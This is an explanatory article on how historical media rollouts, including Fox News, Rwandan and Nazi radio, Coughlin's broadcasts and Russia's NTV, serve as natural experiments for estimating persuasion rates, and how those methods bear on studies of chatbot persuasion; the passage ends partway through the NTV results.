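# What natural experiments from historical media rollouts suggest about conversational AI persuasion at scale

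## How the spread of a new medium becomes a natural experiment

A natural experiment is a comparison in which chance, geography or history, rather than a researcher, determined who got something. In the twentieth century, radio, television and cable news each spread from place to place over years, so some towns had the new medium while similar towns nearby did not yet. Economists and political scientists have used these differences as natural experiments to estimate how much a new medium changed votes, violence and attitudes. Whether these estimates can show how persuasive chatbots will affect a population depends on what they measure, and so on how researchers make them.

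### The trouble with comparing viewers and non-viewers

The simplest way to study media persuasion is to ask people what they watch and what they think. In a 2003 survey of 8,634 Americans, 33% of Fox News viewers wrongly believed that weapons of mass destruction had been found in Iraq, compared with 22% of the whole sample. The gap remained after the pollsters controlled for party. In *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, DellaVigna and Kaplan calculate that if viewing caused the whole gap, the channel would have persuaded about 14% of the people who did not already hold the belief. But people choose media they agree with, and those already inclined to think the weapons existed had more reason to watch Fox News. The 14% therefore combines the channel's influence with viewers' existing leanings, in unknown proportions.

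Following the same people over time may not separate a medium's effect from its audience's choice of it. Larreguy and Marshall (2019), in *The Incentives and Effects of Independent and Government-Controlled Media*, discuss a Mexican survey that re-interviewed voters during the 2000 presidential race. Viewers of channels that favoured a candidate grew to like that candidate more. But voters who were growing to like a candidate for some other reason might have switched to a channel that favoured that candidate. Chatbots raise the same difficulty because users choose which assistant to use, what to discuss and when.

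During a rollout, a household chooses whether to watch a channel but has little control over whether the local cable company carries it or a mountain blocks the signal. Researchers therefore compare places where people could get the medium with places where they couldn't, regardless of who used it.

### Two invented towns

Suppose a cable channel with a slant (a consistent tilt towards one side) towards party A arrives in the town of Ashby between two elections. The neighbouring town of Brook does not get it. Party A's vote share moves like this:

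| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby (gets the channel) | 50% | 53% | +3 pp |
| Brook (does not) | 46% | 48% | +2 pp |

After the channel arrives, support for party A is 5 percentage points (pp) higher in Ashby than in Brook. The gap was already 4 pp before that, and support was rising in both towns. Subtracting Brook's change from Ashby's leaves 1 pp. This is the availability effect, the average change the medium produces in places where people can receive it, whether or not they use it.

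Exposure means actual viewing, listening, reading or chatting. Suppose 20% of Ashby's voters watch the channel and nobody in Brook does. If the channel had no effect on non-viewers, the viewers account for the whole 1 pp change, and the average effect among them is 1 ÷ 0.20 = 5 pp. If 5% of Brook's voters actually watch the channel by satellite, the towns differ in exposure by only 15 pp, and the estimate rises to 1 ÷ 0.15, or about 6.7 pp. In the first case, mistaking the 1 pp effect on the town for the 5 pp effect on a viewer, or the reverse, gives an error of a factor of five.

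The division also assumes that the channel affects only people who watch it. If viewers talk to their neighbours and influence people who never watched (a spillover), 5 pp is too high a figure for the viewers themselves. Spillover between towns makes the estimate too low. If Brook's newspaper picks up the channel's stories, people in Brook are affected too, and the subtraction removes part of the effect. A channel that moved the entire country by the same amount would have an estimated availability effect of zero.

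### Staggered entry: before and after, here and there

The subtraction in the table is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (Ashby after − Ashby before) − (Brook after − Brook before)

The comparison assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the channel, Ashby's vote would have changed by as much as Brook's did, though the towns may start from different levels. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences* (Jun and Lee, 2024) sets out the method formally for persuasive messages. It adds a condition of no anticipation, so the "before" figures must come from a time when the medium had not yet affected anyone. It also uses a milder version of parallel trends, which has to hold only among people or places with the same observed characteristics.

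Researchers can't check parallel trends directly, because they can't observe how Ashby would have voted without the channel, but they can look at earlier elections. If Ashby was already moving towards party A faster than Brook was, the 1 pp may be a continuation of that trend. Where many places got the medium in different years, researchers can use an event study, which lines places up by years since entry and plots the gap between those with and without the medium. The gap should stay roughly constant before entry. This check catches slow drifts but not other changes that coincide with entry, such as when a cable company adds channels just as a new suburb goes up and the electorate changes.

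The best-known application is the entry of Fox News into American cable systems from 1996. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that towns with the channel in 2000 had already been more Republican in 1996, so a raw comparison of towns could not have isolated the channel's effect. That earlier difference disappeared when they compared towns in the same county or congressional district with similar cable systems.

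Olken (2009), in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, used a similar before-and-after comparison in Indonesia. Until 1993, viewers outside the capital had a single state channel. Private stations then spread unevenly until the country had 11 major channels. Olken compared the number of channels each subdistrict gained with the change in how many villagers took part in social groups. He had only one measurement from before private television and one from after, so he could not check for an earlier trend. He used this comparison to support another based on mountainous terrain.

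### Signals that terrain blocks

In open space, a broadcast signal weakens with the square of the distance from the transmitter, and hills weaken it further. Two villages equally far from a transmitter can therefore differ in reception because one is behind a ridge, and the ridge's location has nothing to do with television.

Distance is another matter. Broadcasters build transmitters near cities, or wherever they want an audience, so a plain comparison of good and bad reception would set suburbs against back country. In his survey of some 600 villages on Java, Olken compared only villages within the same district, and controlled for elevation and for travel distance to towns. With national data he could go further:

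1. A model of radio propagation takes each transmitter's position, height, power and frequency, together with a digital elevation map, and predicts the signal in every subdistrict.
2. The same model predicts what the signal would be with a clear line of sight.
3. A regression relates the outcome to the real signal while holding the clear-sight signal constant. What remains is almost entirely the work of the terrain in between.

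The assumption is that this terrain affects the outcome only through reception. It fails if the same ridge also cuts the village off from roads, markets or police. A balance test can detect this by checking whether reception is correlated with things it could not have caused. Olken tested 24 village characteristics, many recorded before private television. Three were related to the number of channels at the loose 10% level, about as many as chance would produce. One of the three, whether the village had a social welfare group in 1990, was uncomfortably close to his subject. None of the three was significant after he dropped two outlying subdistricts out of 155, and he reports similar results for the full sample.

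Another test uses a placebo station. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014), which applied the terrain design to Rwandan hate radio, repeated the analysis with the country's other national station, which incited far less. If places with good reception were more violent for other reasons, reception of the other station might also have been associated with violence, but it was not. However, reception of the two stations was uncorrelated after controls, so the placebo could not reveal a flaw specific to the terrain around the hate station's transmitters.

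### A channel's place in the line-up

Studies based on staggered entry or terrain need places without the medium for comparison. By 2002, few such places remained for Fox News, because the great majority of American cable subscribers could get it. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) used differences in the channel's number instead. Viewers tend to start among the low numbers and stop early, so a channel at position 25 gets more viewing than the same channel at position 65. When Fox News's position was one standard deviation lower (a typical difference between cable systems), weekly viewing was about 2.5 minutes higher, averaged over all households, and the Republican share of the presidential vote was about 0.3 percentage points higher. That is a ratio of 0.12 percentage points per weekly minute.

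Statisticians call the channel number an instrument because it shifts exposure and is assumed to affect the outcome in no other way. The assumption would fail if cable managers gave Fox News good channel numbers in conservative towns. Martin and Yurukoglu cite history to argue that this mostly did not happen. In the mid-1990s, many systems were moving from analogue to digital equipment while a wave of new channels was signing contracts, and operators often assigned numbers in order of arrival. They then avoided renumbering so as not to confuse customers.

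Two tests support the assumption that Fox News's channel position was unrelated to local demand for it. The position did not predict how a county had voted in 1996, before Fox News had an audience. The cleaner test uses satellite subscribers, who live in the same zip codes as cable subscribers but all get one national line-up. If Fox News had lower channel numbers in places that already liked it, satellite subscribers there would also have watched more of it, and they did not.

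The estimate is less robust than the checks. When Martin and Yurukoglu compared zip codes within a county rather than within a state, the estimate stayed similar, but its margin of error widened to include zero. It also describes people whose viewing depends on a channel's number, and they may have weaker loyalties than most. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that channel position is "purely an instrument", a way to measure the effect of viewing before scaling it up to the whole audience. That scaling assumes that an extra minute of viewing has the same effect on a devoted viewer who has already watched for hours as on a casual viewer who has watched for a few minutes.

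### Weaknesses that all three designs share

Neighbouring places resemble each other, so five hundred villages in ten valleys carry less information than five hundred unrelated villages, and a formula that treats them as unrelated gives too narrow a margin of error. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) scattered 250 imaginary towns over a map and gave each town two values from unrelated random patterns that varied smoothly across the map. The usual test for a link between the two values should give a false positive about 5% of the time, but it did so in 38% of runs. They also re-examined 30 published studies that trace present-day outcomes to the distant past, and only two stayed significant at the 5% level. That count can't be applied to media studies, because none of the 30 is a media study and some of them compare whole countries.

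*Using Multiple Outcomes to Adjust Standard Errors for Spatial Correlation* (DellaVigna, Imbens and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to media research with a simulation modelled on American counties. The usual standard error, the basic measure of an estimate's uncertainty, was on average half its true size. At that size, an estimate that appears to be three standard errors from zero is only 1.5 away and could be noise. The test found a non-existent effect in 34% of runs. Treating each state as a block reduced this only to 29%, and allowing for similarity within 150 miles reduced it to 30%. Distance is a poor guide because thinly populated Modoc County in California has more in common with rural North Dakota than with California's big counties. DellaVigna and colleagues propose using dozens of other outcomes to learn which counties tend to vary together, which cut false findings to 9%.

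Media researchers have several ways to deal with regional patterns in their data. Comparing places within one small district removes much of the pattern. Yanagizawa-Drott allowed for similarity between villages up to 50 kilometres apart, and his result held at 100 kilometres. However, distance limits like his barely helped in the county simulation, and neither did state blocks. Conley and Kelly suggest replacing the real treatment with random maps of equal smoothness to see how often noise appears to have an effect. Morgan Kelly recommends adding a smooth surface to the regression to absorb regional patterns, and finds that this shrinks estimates markedly. Similar results from different countries and designs are much stronger evidence than a single rollout estimate that only just reaches significance, which should probably count for little.

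**Coverage is a poor stand-in for listening.** Olken, unusually, measured both. Each additional channel a village could receive was associated with 14 more minutes of television and radio a day, an increase of 8%. In the same villages, a cruder measure based on village heads' reports of whether a channel could be received at all predicted no extra viewing. The choice of coverage measure can therefore determine whether a study captures any difference in exposure. For Rwanda, no listening data exist, and about a third of households owned a radio. In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Danning argues that availability is often an unreliable proxy unless researchers know a population's media habits well.

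Larreguy and Marshall give the standard reply that estimates based on access are typically lower bounds on the effect of consuming the content, because they average in people who never tuned in. This assumes the access records are correct, and they may not be. Martin and Yurukoglu found that nearly 40% of the places the earlier Fox News study had counted as lacking the channel actually had it. Such errors should dilute the estimated effect, but Martin and Yurukoglu still confirmed the approximate size of the earlier finding using more accurate records. Larreguy and Marshall also concede that the "treatment" is a station's whole output, so a rollout rarely shows which programme or argument produced the effect.

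Striking findings are more likely to be published. If twenty teams study media that changed nothing, on average one will find an "effect" at the 5% level by luck, and a journal may prefer that paper to the other nineteen. Selection also happens earlier, when researchers choose which medium to study. DellaVigna and Kaplan say they chose Fox News because it spread fast, unevenly and with content unlike its rivals', whereas talk radio and the old networks would have been very hard to study. Published studies therefore overrepresent media that arrived suddenly and had distinctive content.

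It is hard to say how much this inflates the published effects. In Conley and Kelly's simulation of unrelated patterns, 8% of runs passed four standard errors. This undermines the defence that tinkering might push a result just past the threshold of two standard errors but could hardly push it to four or five. A better defence is to re-estimate the effect independently, with other data and another design, as Martin and Yurukoglu did for Fox News.

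### How an experiment with a chatbot differs

In a persuasive AI conversation, a person exchanges messages with a language model (a program trained to produce text) that has been instructed to argue for a position. The person might begin by rating a policy from 0 to 100 and explaining the rating. The model then addresses those reasons, offers facts or arguments, and responds to objections over several turns. Nobody else sees the exchange, and its text varies with the reasons each person gives, unlike a television broadcast, which is the same for every viewer and cannot respond to them.

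A chatbot released on the internet usually reaches neighbouring towns on the same day, so researchers can't compare a town that has it with one that gets it later. They therefore mostly study persuasion by chatbots with randomized survey experiments. They recruit participants, randomly assign them to talk to the persuasive model or do a neutral task, and compare their answers afterwards. Random assignment removes the problem of people choosing media they agree with. Researchers also don't have to argue that whatever delayed a medium's arrival, such as a ridge or a cable contract, was unrelated to people's views.

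Controlled experiments are less realistic, a trade-off DellaVigna and Kaplan illustrate with an older study. In it, 1,716 people in southern California watched news clips, some of which contained a 30-second political advertisement. Stated support for the sponsor's party was 56.8% among those who saw the advertisement and 53.0% among those who did not. But the researchers asked immediately after the viewing, when any effect was fresh, and recorded voting intentions rather than votes. People may also answer differently in a laboratory than during a campaign. A field experiment that gave away newspaper subscriptions before the 2005 election for governor of Virginia was more realistic, but it still relied on people's own reports of their vote and had only 1,011 subjects in one county.

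In the terms of the invented towns, a survey experiment estimates something like the 5 pp effect among viewers, while a rollout study estimates the 1 pp effect across the town. The match with the 5 pp is inexact because an experiment includes people who would never have tuned in and measures the effect within minutes. Converting an experimental estimate into a population-wide one requires at least two more numbers: reach, the share of the population that meets the persuasive content, and persistence, the share of the initial effect that remains after a stated time. If a conversation moves people by 5 pp, 20% of voters have one, and half the effect lasts until election day, the overall shift among voters is 5 × 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.5 pp, before accounting for spillover or the effect of the other side's chatbots.

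## The persuasion rate and the case of Fox News

Economists mostly compare the persuasiveness of different media using a measure from one study of the arrival of Fox News on American cable. The channel shifted the vote by about half a percentage point in the towns that got it. That could make it mildly or very persuasive, depending on who counts as a viewer.

### The arrival of Fox News

Rupert Murdoch launched Fox News, a 24-hour channel, in October 1996, a month before a presidential election. Cable companies then added it town by town, partly depending on when they had signed a contract. By November 2000, AT&T Broadband, which had bought a company that signed early, offered it in 32.5% of its towns, while Adelphia, which signed late, offered it in 7.5%. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) matched cable listings to election returns for 9,256 towns in 28 states. A fifth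 of these towns, with about a third of the population, had the channel by 2000. The study compared the change in the Republican share of the two-party presidential vote from 1996 to 2000 between towns with and without the channel.

The raw comparison points the wrong way. The Republican share rose by 5.9 pp in towns with Fox News and by 7.1 pp in towns without it. But the Fox News towns were more urban and had far bigger cable systems, with about 45 channels against 25. The estimate changes as the comparison takes account of such differences and gives each town weight according to its votes:

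| What the comparison holds constant | Effect on Republican share | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.25 pp | 0.37 |
| Census characteristics | +0.27 pp | 0.24 |
| Census characteristics and cable system | +0.80 pp | 0.26 |
| The same, within congressional districts | +0.42 pp | 0.15 |
| The same, within counties | +0.69 pp | 0.14 |

The headline range of 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points comes from the last two rows. There is good reason to prefer them, because only neighbouring towns with similar cable systems had similar political histories. But the estimate is negative before controls are added, so it depends heavily on them, and the standard errors do not reflect that dependence.

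DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate the national shift at 0.19 percentage points, or about 200,000 votes, using the midpoint of the range and the third of the population with access. The same calculation gives 10,757 votes in Florida, where George W. Bush's official margin was 537. Florida was not among the 28 states they studied, so its figure assumes that voters there responded like those elsewhere.

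Fox News also raised the Republican share in Senate races by about 0.7 percentage points, although it barely covered most of them. The exception was Hillary Clinton's race against Rick Lazio in New York. They got 99 mentions on two of the channel's main shows in the two months before the election, while all other Senate candidates together got 73. The effect in New York was not detectably larger, though the estimate is imprecise. DellaVigna and Kaplan conclude that the channel shifted people's general politics as well as their opinion of Bush.

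The evidence on turnout is less consistent. Comparisons within counties suggest that Fox News raised the number of votes cast by 1.8%, but comparisons within districts suggest an increase of 0.5%, which could be due to chance. The increase was concentrated in Democratic districts, where the effect on vote share also tended to be larger. The channel may have brought out conservatives who had not been voting.

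### Placebo tests and an earlier null result

To check for earlier trends, DellaVigna and Kaplan ran the same comparison on elections from before the channel had an audience. The estimates were −0.24 pp for 1992 to 1996 and +0.26 pp for 1988 to 1992, neither of them significant. These checks are limited because fewer than half the towns had data for the earlier elections. The 1988 to 1992 estimate is compatible with values from about −0.25 to +0.77 pp, a range that includes the estimated effect of Fox News.

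A more precise test uses towns that got the channel between 2000 and 2003. If Fox News tended to enter towns that were already turning Republican, these towns should have shifted before it arrived. But between 1996 and 2000 their vote changed almost exactly as it did in towns that still lacked the channel in 2003, with a difference of 0.01 percentage points and a standard error of 0.12.

An earlier draft of the study found no effect. It covered 24 states, gave every town equal weight and kept 546 towns with doubtful records. In more than half of those towns, only part of the town could get the channel. DellaVigna and Kaplan reintroduced these choices one at a time. Equal weighting lowered the estimates by about 0.3 percentage points, including the doubtful towns lowered them by another 0.2, and limiting the sample to 24 states made little difference.

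Their reasons for the new choices are sensible. Equal weights make a village count as much as a city, and errors in the access records dilute the estimated effect. But analysts who change a specification after a null result have more chances to find an effect, which makes the independent re-estimate by Martin and Yurukoglu more important.

If the standard errors are doubled, as the simulation by DellaVigna, Imbens and colleagues would suggest, the within-county estimate is about 2.5 standard errors from zero and the within-district estimate only 1.4. Doubling is probably too large a correction for a comparison between neighbouring towns.

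### From a shift in towns to a rate among viewers

The persuasion rate is the share of exposed people, among those who would not have acted anyway, whom a message led to act. Calculating it takes these quantities:

- **yT** and **yC** are the shares of people who take the action, such as voting Republican, in places with the message (T, for treatment) and without it (C, for control).
- **eT** and **eC** are the shares of people exposed to the message in those places.
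- **y0** is the share who would take the action if nobody met the message.
- **f** is the persuasion rate.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, give the reasoning behind the formula. Suppose that exposure is random and that the message works on the same fraction f of everyone not yet persuaded. In places with the message, the share who act is then

yT = y0 + eT × f × (1 − y0)

and the same holds for places without it, with eC in place of eT. Subtracting one from the other gives yT − yC = (eT − eC) × f × (1 − y0), and so

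f = (yT − yC) ÷ (eT − eC) ÷ (1 − y0)

Researchers rarely observe y0, so they usually substitute yC. The approximation is good when few people in the control places were exposed to the message or when its effect was small.

Suppose a channel raises a party's vote by 0.5 pp in a town where half the voters did not already support the party. If the channel's arrival raised the share of people watching by 10 pp, the effect per additional viewer is 0.5 ÷ 10, or 5 pp. Only half of those viewers were open to persuasion, so the persuasion rate is 10%. If a stricter definition of watching puts the rise in viewing at only 4 pp, the same change in votes implies an effect per viewer of 12.5 pp and a persuasion rate of 25%.

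DellaVigna and Kaplan had two measures of Fox News's audience, both from Scarborough Research. The recall measure counts everyone who said they had watched the channel in the past seven days, 16.6% of the matched sample. The diary measure counts those whose viewing diary for the week showed at least one full half-hour of it, 3.5% of the sample. Using 11,388 respondents in 568 towns, they estimated how much access to Fox News on cable raised the diary audience. They could not do the same for the recall audience, so they estimated that effect by multiplying the diary result by 3.43, the ratio of CNN's recall audience to its diary audience.

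| | Within districts | Within counties |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on Republican share | 0.42 pp | 0.69 pp |
| Extra viewers, recall measure | 12.7 pp | 8.6 pp |
| Persuasion rate, recall measure | 3.4% | 8.3% |
| Extra viewers, diary measure | 3.7 pp | 2.5 pp |
| Persuasion rate, diary measure | 11.6% | 28.3% |

The abstract of DellaVigna and Kaplan's working paper, *The Fox News Effect* (2006), gives a persuasion rate of 3 to 8%, based on the recall measure. The published article adds the diary measure, which widens the range to 3 to 28%. The estimated effect on votes is 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in both versions.

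Neither measure is clearly right. If people who watched for ten minutes also changed their votes, the diary-based rate is too high, because it attributes those votes to a small group of heavier viewers. The recall-based rate is too low if people wrongly remembered watching. The 28.3% estimate also has a standard error of about 10 points. A forecast has to apply each rate to the audience it was calculated from, because applying the diary rate to the recall audience would overstate the shift in votes by a factor of more than three.

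The invented example divides by one half, which doubles the result. For Fox News, DellaVigna and Kaplan multiply by only 1.024. Their outcome is a share of votes cast, but the people the channel might persuade include the 44% of adults who did not vote. Converting a Democratic voter adds a Republican vote and removes a Democratic one, while mobilizing a non-voter only adds a Republican vote. Turnout was 56% of adults and Democratic voters were about 31% of adults, so these corrections nearly cancel out.

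### Persuasion rates in other media

DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculated persuasion rates for studies of voters, consumers, donors and investors. These are most of their figures for voters:

| Message | Outcome | Time span | Change in outcome | Difference in exposure | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News on cable, US, 2000 | Republican vote | 0–4 years | 0.4 pp | 3.7 pp | 11.6% |
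| Independent channel NTV, Russia, 1999 | Vote for anti-Putin parties | 3 months | 6.3 pp | 47 pp | 7.7% |
| Free *Washington Post*, Virginia, 2005 | Democratic vote (self-reported) | 2 months | 11.2 pp | 94 pp | 19.5% |
| Expected newspaper endorsement, US, 2000 | Support for Al Gore | Few weeks | 0.5 pp | 100 pp | 2.0% |
| Surprising newspaper endorsement, US, 2000 | Support for Al Gore | Few weeks | 3.1 pp | 100 pp | 6.5% |
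| Television, US, 1940s–1950s | Not voting | 10 years | 2.0 pp | 80 pp | 4.4% |
| Local newspapers, US, 1869–1928 | Voting | 0–4 years | 1.0 pp | 25 pp | 12.9% |
| Door-to-door canvassing, New Haven, 1998 | Voting | Few days | 2.4 pp | 27.9 pp | 15.6% |
| Phone calls by a youth campaign, four cities, 2000 | Voting | Few days | 5.1 pp | 73.7 pp | 20.4% |
| Mailed reminders, New Haven, 1998 | Voting | Few days | 0.6 pp | 100 pp (assumed) | 1.0% |

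NTV shifted the vote about fifteen times as much as Fox News did, despite having a lower persuasion rate, because far more people watched it. A message's effect on an election can depend more on how many people it reaches than on how persuasive it is.

The order of the rows by persuasion rate means little. The Fox News entry is one of four estimates. With the recall measure it could be 3.4%, below NTV, and with the diary measure and county comparisons it would be 28.3%, above everything else in the table. The *Washington Post* experiment appears here at 19.5%, but DellaVigna and Kaplan had put it at 10.9%. They started from Democratic votes as a share of all respondents, including nonvoters, while the later table starts from the Democratic share of the vote.

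Differences within a single study are easier to trust because the estimates come from the same data and method. In one such study, a newspaper's endorsement of Gore was about three times as persuasive when readers did not expect it as when they did.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow note that the persuasion rate depends on the quality of the message, the sender's incentives and what receivers already believe. Economists, including Bursztyn and Yang in 2022, have still continued to compile persuasion rates, and Jun and Lee describe the rate as a standard metric for comparing settings.

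### Where the usual formula goes wrong

Jun and Lee (2022), in *Identifying the effect of persuasion*, define the persuasion rate as the probability that a person acts when exposed, given that they would not have acted without exposure. They show that the usual formula generally does not estimate this probability for any group of people.

The problem is that the formula's two divisions apply to different groups of people. Some people, whom statisticians call compliers, watch a channel only if their cable company carries it. Others would watch it by satellite anyway or would never watch it. Only the compliers' viewing differs between towns with and without cable access, so dividing the change in votes by the change in viewing gives the average effect among compliers. The formula then divides by the share of the whole town not yet persuaded, but compliers may be quite unlike the rest of the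 town.

In a hypothetical town of 100 voters, 50 already support the party. Ten voters are compliers, none of them supporters, and the other 90 never watch. When the channel arrives, it wins over six of the ten compliers, so the true persuasion rate among them is 60%. The usual formula gives 6 ÷ 10 ÷ 0.5 = 120%, which is impossible for a share of people. If most compliers already supported the party, the formula would instead understate the rate.

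Impossible values occur in practice. Chen and Yang gave Chinese students access to uncensored internet, encouraged them to use it, and reported persuasion rates for eleven behaviours and attitudes. When Jun and Lee recomputed these rates, six were above 100%, and the highest was 193%. The correct figures for compliers alone ranged from 39% to 87%. The usual formula had overstated nine of the eleven rates and understated two. In *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025), Jun and Lee found the same problem with a study of voting against Silvio Berlusconi's coalition. The formula gives a rate of 17%, which they argue is not valid for any meaningful group.

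**The data can often only narrow the persuasion rate to a range.** Jun and Lee assume that access to the message is as good as random, that access makes nobody less likely to watch, and that the message stops nobody from taking the action. Under these assumptions, the persuasion rate for the whole population is at least (yT − yC) ÷ (1 − yC). It equals this minimum if the message would have no effect on people whose viewing does not depend on access. In the earlier example, the minimum is 0.5 ÷ 50, or 1%. The upper limit is often close to 100%, because the message might have persuaded everyone who never watches if they had watched. For compliers, the rate is at least the effect per additional viewer, which in the example is 5% with the broad definition of watching and 12.5% with the strict one.

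Jun and Lee reanalysed the Fox News data in this way, using the diary audience. For the population as a whole, the persuasion rate lies somewhere between about 1% and nearly 100%, so the data barely constrain it. For compliers, the people Fox News newly reached, the rate is at least 12% in comparisons within districts or 38% in comparisons within counties. The critique therefore does not show that Fox News had little effect on them. The first minimum is slightly above the corresponding original diary rate, and the second is well above it. Both rely on the diary measure's narrow definition of a viewer, and using an audience as large as the recall measure's would cut them to roughly 3% and 11%.

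The same method turns most of the turnout figures in the comparison table into wide ranges. The usual 15.6% for canvassing in New Haven becomes 4% to 100%, and the 12.9% for local newspapers becomes 3% to 100%. The range for television's effect on staying home is narrower, at 4% to 39%, because most people in places with television were exposed to it.

The usual formula for the persuasion rate is correct when everyone offered the message receives it, nobody else does, and the message dissuades nobody. An experiment comes close to meeting these conditions when every participant assigned to a persuasive chatbot talks to it. Its persuasion rate is then valid for its participants.

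### Rates from before-and-after comparisons

Jun and Lee have also worked out persuasion rates for rollouts with difference-in-differences, most recently in an August 2026 revision of their paper on that method. They separate two questions:

- The *forward* rate is the share of people in treated places who acted because of the message, out of those who would not have acted without it.
- The *backward* rate is the share who acted because of the message, out of everyone in treated places who acted.

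In the invented town of Ashby, party A reached 53% of the vote with the channel and, assuming parallel trends, would have reached 52% without it. The forward rate is therefore 1 ÷ 48, or 2.1%. The backward rate is 1 ÷ 53, or 1.9%, so about one in fifty of party A's voters owed their choice to the channel. Both rates measure the effect of having the channel available, rather than of watching it.

The method requires choosing whether to assume that, without the channel, the two towns would have moved in parallel in percentage points or in odds. The choice makes almost no difference for Ashby and Brook, but it can matter when the places start with very different shares, the trend is strong and the shares are close to 0 or 100%. Jun and Lee recommend reporting estimates on both scales.

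The persuasion rate also assumes no backlash, which may not hold for real audiences. In the Virginia newspaper experiment, free subscriptions to the right-leaning *Washington Times* also appeared to raise the Democratic vote, though the effect was not statistically significant. The researchers suggested that readers were responding more to news of Republican scandals than to the paper's slant. If a message wins over some people and puts off others, the forward and backward formulas measure only the net movement, so they give minimums for the share it persuaded.

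### Dose, duration, mobilization and spillover

Even a correctly estimated persuasion rate does not adjust for the amount of exposure. Someone who saw one advertisement and someone who watched a channel for four years both count as "exposed". A person who watched Fox News for half an hour a week from its launch until the 2000 election would have seen about 100 hours of it. The laboratory study of 30-second political advertisements gives a persuasion rate of 8%, which is within the range for Fox News, but this does not mean that a 30-second advertisement is as persuasive as years of cable news.

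The persuasion rate also doesn't specify a time period, and the comparison table mixes effects over a few days with effects over a decade. The Fox News effect showed no sign of fading by 2004, although the channel's growing audience may have hidden some fading.

It is unclear how much of the Fox News effect came from converting voters and how much from mobilizing non-voters. In their chapter on media bias, DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that mobilization accounts for anywhere from a sixth of the effect to all of it. The persuasion rate depends on this split. Their inputs for the recall measure within districts imply that the channel persuaded 3.4% of all non-Republican viewers. The same shift in votes would mean it persuaded about 6% of Democratic viewers if it only converted Democrats, or about 8% of the non-voters who watched if it only brought out non-voters.

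Spillover within a town inflates the persuasion rate. If two-fifths of the half-point gain in the earlier example came from neighbours who had not watched but had talked to viewers, the rate among viewers would be 6% instead of 10%, though the election result would be the same. Fox News also reached people who did not watch the channel through short news segments it supplied to local Fox stations, including stations in places where cable did not carry it.

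## Slant, control and rival sources

Fox News entered a market in which Americans could already watch CNN and the broadcast networks. In other countries, the government has controlled the new medium, or the new medium has been the only national broadcaster the government did not run. Studies of Germany, Russia, Ukraine and the 1930s United States suggest that a medium's effect depends heavily on who controls it and what else its audience can hear, and that these factors can even reverse the effect.

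### One set of transmitters, two messages

Germany's Weimar Republic, the democracy that preceded Nazi rule, introduced political radio news that favoured the government of the day. Control of the stations changed abruptly when Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. For the next five weeks they campaigned for the Nazis ahead of the 5 March election, the last that other parties could contest. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues compared places with stronger and weaker radio signals. They found that Nazi support grew more slowly where people could receive radio while the republic ran the news, but that the broadcasts of early 1933 reversed that effect.

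A common worry about rollout studies is that places with good reception may have been richer or better connected. The reversal addresses this better than most balance tests do, because a fixed difference of that kind would have to hurt the Nazis under one government and help them under the next. A more serious rival explanation is that something else changed at the same time as the broadcasts. The March campaign took place amid arrests and violence against the left, and if repression was harsher in towns with good reception, the estimated effect of radio would include some of the effect of repression.

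An American broadcaster in the same decade changed sides but kept his network of stations. Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, began with religious broadcasts in the 1920s and turned to economics and politics during the Depression. When CBS dropped him, he bought airtime from individual stations. By the mid-1930s he had about 30 million listeners a week. He supported Franklin D. Roosevelt in 1933, but by 1936 he was calling the president a liar and had co-founded the Union Party to oppose him. Of the 33 stations that carried him in 1936, 25 had also carried him in 1933, so he could hardly have chosen most of them in order to attack Roosevelt.

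*Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (Wang 2021) estimated how Coughlin's attack affected Roosevelt's vote, using Olken's terrain method to compare counties within the same state. The comparison leaves out the South, where Coughlin had no stations and few potential listeners. Where the signal was one standard deviation stronger, Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote was about 2.4 pp lower, or roughly 4% of his average share. Republicans gained about 2 pp, most of what he lost.

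Several checks suggest that the effect came from Coughlin's broadcasts rather than from radio in general. The strength of his signal did not predict how counties voted between 1920 and 1932, after controlling for other county characteristics. Network stations that did not carry him had no detectable effect. A difference-in-differences comparison of the same counties from 1932 to 1936, as his message changed, confirms the main result. In the late 1930s, cities where his signal was one standard deviation stronger were about 9 percentage points more likely to have a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation. Wang explains in the American Economic Association's *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021) that this link appeared only after the broadcasts had become more anti-Semitic.

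Even after the main geographic controls, counties with a stronger signal differed in unemployment, radio ownership and the share of elderly people. Wang controls for all three, but the imbalance in unemployment is still a concern because unemployment could have affected votes in a Depression election.

Coughlin's influence outlasted his broadcasts. He left the air in 1940, yet Roosevelt's vote share was still about 3 percentage points lower in 1940 and 1944 for each additional standard deviation of signal strength. The effect on the Democratic vote fell sharply after Roosevelt died in 1945, then declined further over the next two decades. The sharp fall suggests that much of the lasting effect came from listeners' dislike of Roosevelt himself.

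In the American Economic Association interview, Wang puts Coughlin's persuasion rate at about 28%, compared with about 11% for Fox News and 6 to 20% for news media in most studies. The highest estimate from DellaVigna and Kaplan's Fox News data is also 28%, so the contrast with Fox News is weaker than it looks.

### Hearing one side or two

When Russians elected a parliament in December 1999, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government. About three-quarters of the population could receive it. The state channels promoted Unity, a party only a few months old that supported the prime minister, Vladimir Putin. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, compared areas with and without NTV's signal, on the argument that reception was close to accidental among otherwise similar places. They found that NTV's availability changed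 three things:

- The government party's vote fell by 8.9 pp.
- The combined vote of the main opposition parties rose by 6.3 pp.
- Turnout fell by 3.8 pp.

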